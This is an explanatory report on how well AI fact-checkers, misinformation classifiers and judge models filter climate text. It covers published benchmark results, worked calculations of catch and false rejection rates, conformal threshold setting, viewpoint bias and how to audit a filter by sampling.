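| Climinator | 62.9% | 97.1% | 153 of 156 | 2 of 14 |
| GPT-4 | 49.7% | 95.8% | 152 of 154 | 5 of 13 |
| Always answering "incorrect" | | 91.8% | 156 of 156 | 14 of 14 |

A program that called every claim incorrect would score 92%, which makes the system's 97% less impressive. Searching the sources barely changed how many incorrect claims the system caught. The search may have led it to reject fewer correct claims, but there were too few correct claims to be sure.

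Wrongly rejected claims matter more in generated text, where most claims are true. If a checker rejects two in every 14 true claims, and its errors are independent, it will flag 79% of ten-claim texts that contain no errors. But a result of 2 in 14 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 43%, so it would be worth testing the checker on a few hundred claims known to be sound before adapting it.

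Climinator did much worse with seven verdict classes than with two. The finer verdicts separate errors from claims that are imprecise or lack context, so they come closer to measuring frame drift. One newspaper claimed that the Amazon was near a tipping point between rainforest and savannah. Climinator called this mostly accurate, while Climate Feedback called it imprecise because the study behind the claim did not support such urgency. The study's lead author said the statement did not in itself misrepresent the work, so experts can reasonably differ on a verdict like this.

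The results also depend on the collection of sources. The WMO collection was small, and the model that used it could not reach a verdict on 25% of the claims. When Leippold and colleagues gave a model only reports that deny mainstream climate science, its accuracy was 31%. They then paired that model with one that used the IPCC's reports. After one round of debate, 64 of the 170 claims were unresolved, but after a second the system's accuracy was 95%. The researchers credit the debate, but the mediator may also have favoured the consensus because of its training, although they had changed its prompt to discourage this.

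*Building CLIMINATOR to Combat Misinformation in a Changing Climate* describes keeping the sources current as a continuing challenge. A checker with outdated sources could reject a correct new figure.

Newer models still struggle to compare claims with evidence. *ClimateCheck 2026* (Abu Ahmad, Upravitelev and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which systems found research abstracts relevant to social media claims, then decided whether each abstract supported the claim, refuted it or did not settle it. The best entry used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and scored an F1 of 0.74 out of 1. When an abstract did not settle a claim, that entry wrongly labelled it as support 27% of the time. A filter with the same fault would pass some sentences whose citations are on topic but don't support them.

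### Models trained on expert labels

Detectors of known false claims don't need to search for sources. Developers train them on texts that experts have labelled, and the detectors look for similar texts. Allaham, Lokmanoglu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLMs for Governance with Human Oversight*, used CARDS, a collection of paragraphs from 53 climate-sceptic websites. Experts had sorted the paragraphs into five kinds of false or misleading claim, or marked them as containing none:

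- global warming is not happening
- human greenhouse gases are not causing it
- climate impacts are not bad
- climate solutions won't work
- the climate movement or climate science is unreliable.

The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-3.5 Turbo on about 23,000 of these paragraphs for $107 and tested it on 2,904 others. The general models received instructions based on the experts' coding manual but no further training. The scores are macro-F1.

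| Model | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned | 0.84 |
| RoBERTa, a small model trained on CARDS | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 |
| GPT-4 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.67 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, not fine-tuned | 0.53 |
| Best open-weight model | 0.28 |

Fine-tuning helped mainly by reducing false alarms. GPT-4o found slightly more of the paragraphs in each category than the fine-tuned model (84% against 81%, on average), but only 70% of its labels were right, compared with 88% of the fine-tuned model's. The result for open-weight models is weak evidence of what such models can do, because the researchers could afford to run only small ones. In Science News' *Spotting climate misinformation with AI requires expertly trained models*, the misinformation researcher Hannah Metzler calls the poor performance of those models an obvious outcome.

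Allaham and colleagues also compared the two trained models with two experts on 914 paragraphs from articles that low-credibility websites published and people shared on social media. The published scores imply that the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged about 93% of the paragraphs with a false or misleading claim and 6% of those without one, while RoBERTa flagged about 65% and 4%.

The model's 93% catch rate would probably be lower in ordinary use. The researchers chose about half the sample from paragraphs that the fine-tuned model had already flagged, and these are likely to be much rarer in practice. Suppose the model flags only 10% of a large collection, and its labels are as accurate as in the sample. It would then catch about 63% of the false claims, because the rest would be among the 90% of paragraphs it didn't flag.

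### Whether general models have caught up

GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo are now old, and the evidence on newer models is mixed. The ClimateCheck competition included a similar task, with the CARDS categories divided into 27 narrower ones. GPT-5.1, without fine-tuning, had a macro-F1 of 0.583. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model that reasoned through the categories, scored highest, at 0.625. Another team's fine-tuned system scored 0.597 and the organisers' scored 0.514, so fine-tuning gave no clear advantage on this test. These scores are lower than those of Allaham and colleagues partly because the categories are narrower, and even the four human annotators all agreed on only two-thirds of the claims.

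*Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026) found the opposite in a test of classifying how 900 Reddit comments responded to false claims about the environment, health and immigration. A fine-tuned RoBERTa model scored 0.62, while the general models, including recent commercial ones, scored at most 0.50. The general models were especially likely to miss comments that expressed belief in the false claim.

General models have probably caught up with small trained models at recognising explicit climate myths, but perhaps not at recognising indirect endorsements of them. These tests predate the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better. Energy use is another reason to train a small model. One ClimateCheck team found that its most reasoning-heavy methods used about 25 times as much energy as answering directly, which matters when processing a large batch.

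With either approach, a detector may still miss new myths. Experts in Allaham and colleagues' study found many false claims about human health effects that the fine-tuned model could not classify because its training data had no category for them.

### What CLINB showed about judge models

A judge model can apply several criteria at once, but its verdicts depend heavily on the information in its prompt. Huebscher and colleagues tested this by removing parts of the instructions for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judge in their CLINB benchmark. The full prompt included a rubric for each question and identified invalid web addresses. The table gives the resulting Elo scores.

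| Source of the answer | Full prompt | No rubrics | No evidence checks | Only asked to pick the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1157 | 1185 | 1230 | 1314 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1144 | 1165 | 1087 | 1094 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1019 | 1016 | 1321 | 1504 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 968 | 955 | 1055 | 1037 |
| Person editing Gemini 2.5 Flash | 945 | 869 | 749 | 567 |

Without the evidence checks, o3 rose from third place to first, even though it had the highest share of invented web addresses. When the judge was given only a simple request, o3's lead grew and the human-edited answers fell much further behind. Huebscher and colleagues suggest that this exposes the judge's underlying preferences, such as for style over substance and for AI text over human text. An untested judge could therefore pass polished texts with invented references.

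Removing the rubrics had little effect on the leading models, but it changed the judge's explanations. With a rubric, the judge often gave high scores to statements that matched the expected answer but had no valid source, while without one it ignored unsupported statements more strictly. A publisher who wants texts to be both correct and well sourced should therefore ask for separate verdicts on correctness and sourcing.

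The checker couldn't open many of the sources, up to half of the total, so the evidence checks did not cover their content. A filter should mark such references "not checked" instead of passing them, so that someone with access can read them.

The judge also rated GPT-5 far higher than the academics did. Huebscher and colleagues concluded that the senior scientists, who reviewed some of these disagreements, sided with the judge. But these scientists had revised the judge's rubrics, so some of the agreement may come from using the same standard. A fairer test would use experts who hadn't helped write the rubrics.

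CLINB's judge compared each pair of answers in both orders, because judge models can favour whichever answer comes first. A publisher whose filter judges one text at a time can easily adapt this safeguard by repeating each judgement and sending texts with inconsistent verdicts to a person.

### Human reviewers with AI critiques

People miss faults too. In Bulian and colleagues' test on 30 examples with planted faults, most raters noticed the fault in 60% of examples without AI critiques and 77% with them. The difference is only about five examples, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

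Even when they worked without critiques, raters who had used them before also found more faults than raters who had never seen any. Bulian and colleagues suggest the raters had learned what to look for. Showing new reviewers critiques of sample texts may therefore be useful training, even if they later work without critiques. Raters also gave higher scores when they found a critique unhelpful, which suggests they did not simply accept every complaint.

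A critique can still draw attention away from faults that it doesn't mention. As a precaution, reviewers can record their own verdict before they open the critique. Comparing it with their final verdict also shows how often the critique changes a reviewer's mind, and whether the change is correct.

### What one filter leaves and what another adds

Suppose a publisher has 1,000 drafts, of which 120 are defective. A filter with an 80% catch rate removes 96 of those and leaves 24. If its false rejection rate is 10%, it also removes 88 of the 880 sound drafts and leaves 792. The publisher keeps 816 drafts, of which 24, or 2.9%, are defective. Nearly half of the 184 rejected drafts were sound.

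In general, if a share *d* of the drafts is defective, the catch rate is *c* and the false rejection rate is *f*, the defective share of what remains is

*d*(1 − *c*) / [*d*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*)].

The share of defective drafts left after filtering depends on the batch as well as the filter. If 400 of the 1,000 drafts were defective, the same filter would leave 80 defective drafts among 620, or 12.9%. A filter that worked well on one prompt can therefore leave too many defective drafts on a prompt that produces more of them, even if its error rates stay the same.

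These error rates are realistic for a good detector of misinformation. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026), a study of cancer misinformation on Reddit, reports results for GPT-5.1 that correspond to a catch rate of 83% and a false rejection rate of 13%. In one test, Gemini 3 Flash had rates of 97% and 17%. In the batch of 1,000 drafts, a filter with Gemini's rates would miss about four defective drafts but discard 150 sound ones. Generated explainers may have subtler faults than Reddit posts, so catch rates for them could be lower.

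The publisher might then add another filter with the same 80% and 10% rates. How much this helps depends on whether the two filters make the same mistakes.

| Filtering | Drafts kept | Defective drafts kept | Defective share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 120 | 12.0% |
| One filter | 816 | 24 | 2.9% |
| Two filters with independent errors | 718 | 5 | 0.7% |
| Two filters with partly shared errors | 727 | 14 | 2.0% |
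| Two filters with identical errors | 816 | 24 | 2.9% |

If the filters' errors are independent, the added filter catches 80% of the 24 defective drafts that the other one missed. The row for partly shared errors uses an assumed rate of only 40%, because drafts that one filter misses are often hard for the other to catch. A publisher who wrongly assumed independence would expect five defective drafts to get past both filters, but about three times as many would.

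Real systems share many errors. In ClimateCheck's classification task, the five systems gave a wrong or incomplete answer for 19% of the claims on average. If their errors had been independent, all five would have failed together on about 1 in 4,000 claims, but they did so on seven of the 172. A majority vote was also slightly less accurate than the best system alone (84.3% correct against 85.5%).

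Two judge models trained on similar text are likely to make the same mistakes, especially if they use the same prompt. Combining filters that use different evidence usually works better. For instance, a judge model and a link check are less likely to fail on the same draft.

### Setting a threshold with conformal filtering

Many filters score each text, and the publisher has to choose the minimum score to accept. Raising this threshold removes more defective texts but also more sound ones. Conformal filtering uses a sample of human-checked texts to choose a threshold with a known limit on how often it will fail. *Filtering with Confidence* (Wu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to generated data.

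Suppose a publisher picks 99 prompts at random from a long list, generates ten texts from each, and has people check all 990. A judge model scores every text from 0 to 1. The publisher then takes these steps:

1. For each prompt, find the highest score that any defective text received, or 0 if none was defective.
2. Put the 99 results in order, from lowest to highest.
3. Use the 90th as the threshold. If it is 0.83, keep only new texts that score above 0.83.

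The filter has at least a 90% chance of removing every defective text for a new prompt from the same list. If all 100 prompts come from the same source, the new prompt's highest defective score is equally likely to fall at any position from 1st to 100th when ranked with the other 99 from lowest to highest. In 90 of those positions, it is no higher than the threshold, so the filter removes all the defective texts. With *n* checked prompts and an accepted failure rate α, the threshold is the result at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

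The guarantee limits how often any defective text remains for a prompt. It does not mean that 90% of the remaining texts are sound. Wu and colleagues also describe a version that allows a chosen number of defective texts to remain for each prompt.

The method assumes that the checked texts and the new ones come independently from the same source. This assumption fails if the publisher changes the model, rewrites the prompt or switches topics, such as from hurricanes to carbon taxes. It can also fail if users start asking about a new myth, and Metzler points out that climate misinformation constantly changes. After any such change, people need to check a fresh sample and recalculate the threshold.

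Even if the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over all prompts, so the filter could fail on 2% of prompts about hurricanes and 18% of those about taxes. Wu and colleagues adjust the threshold for each item to reduce such differences, but their guarantee for particular kinds of item is only approximate. They tested the method on tasks such as classifying topics and detecting fraud, not on climate text.

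The guarantee holds even with a poor scoring model, but the filter can become useless. If the model often gives defective texts very high scores, the threshold will be so high that almost nothing passes.

### When a filter removes one viewpoint more often

A filter can leave few defective texts in a batch and still distort it. Suppose a batch contains 1,000 opinion pieces about a carbon tax, half for and half against, and 60 on each side are defective. The filter catches 80% of the defective pieces on both sides, but wrongly rejects 5% of the sound pieces that favour the tax and 25% of those that oppose it.

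| | For the tax | Against the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 500 | 500 |
| Sound drafts wrongly rejected | 22 | 110 |
| Defective drafts kept | 12 | 12 |
| Total kept | 430 | 342 |

Opponents of the tax now account for 44% of the batch instead of 50%. Only 3.1% of the remaining drafts are defective, so the usual error rate doesn't reveal the problem. Another filter with the same bias would reduce the opponents' share to about 38%, even if its errors were otherwise independent.

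The CARDS categories could cause this kind of bias. In Allaham and colleagues' study, experts found false or misleading claims in 423 of the social media paragraphs, and 274 of those were in the category "climate solutions won't work". Some arguments in this category misstate evidence, but Abu Ahmad and colleagues describe its claims as mainly value judgements or economic arguments. A detector trained on these labels might reject a reasonable article against a carbon tax because it resembles the training examples.

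Catch rates can also differ between viewpoints. The ClimateCheck systems were best at recognising evidence against claims that climate impacts are not bad, and worst with claims that solutions won't work or that climate science is unreliable. A research abstract about temperature can't easily refute the claim that researchers are dishonest. A filter built on such a system could let through more attacks on scientists than false claims about impacts.

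A filter can be biased against a topic rather than a side in a debate. The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled 14 paragraphs as playing down climate impacts, and the experts agreed with only eight. Allaham and colleagues found that the model tended to treat statements about effects on animals and plants as false. Used as a filter, it might remove too much text about wildlife from a general batch on climate impacts.

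### Auditing a sample

To measure a filter's error rates, people have to check some of the rejected texts as well as some of the kept ones. If they checked only the kept texts, they could estimate how many defects remain but not how many sound texts the filter threw away. In this example, reviewers check random samples from the batch of 1,000 drafts after one round of filtering.

| Group | Texts | Checked | Defective in the sample | Estimated defective in the group |
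|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 816 | 200 | 6 | 24 |
| Rejected | 184 | 100 | 52 | 96 |

The filter rejected an estimated 96 flawed drafts and kept 24, so its catch rate was 80%. It also rejected an estimated 88 sound drafts and kept 792, a false rejection rate of 10%. These estimates scale each sample up to the size of its group before combining the two groups. Adding the raw samples together would overstate the catch rate at 52 / 58, or 90%, because the reviewers checked a larger share of the rejected drafts than of the kept ones.

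The estimates are still rough. Finding six defective drafts among 200 is compatible with a true rate of about 1.4% to 6.4%, or between 11 and 52 defective drafts among those kept. Even if the estimate for the rejected drafts were exact, the catch rate could be anywhere from about 65% to 90%. If reviewers find no defects in a sample of *n* texts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, so it takes about 300 clean texts to show that fewer than 1% are defective.

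Reviewers should not know whether the filter kept or rejected a text, because they may look harder for faults in a rejected one. Two people should also check some of the same texts independently. If they often disagree about which texts are defective, the rules for judging defects need more work before anyone can measure how well the filter performs.

The auditor checks for bias by calculating the false rejection rate separately for each viewpoint, subject and language. A more direct test uses matched pairs of sound texts that differ only in the side they take. If the filter rejects 5 of 100 texts for a carbon tax and 25 of the 100 matching texts against it, the difference is too large to be due to chance.

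Generating more texts for the side that lost more restores the numbers, but the filter may keep rejecting the same arguments. If it rejects every objection about cost as misinformation, the new articles against the tax that pass will all make other objections. The auditor should therefore read the sound texts that the filter rejected and note which arguments they share.
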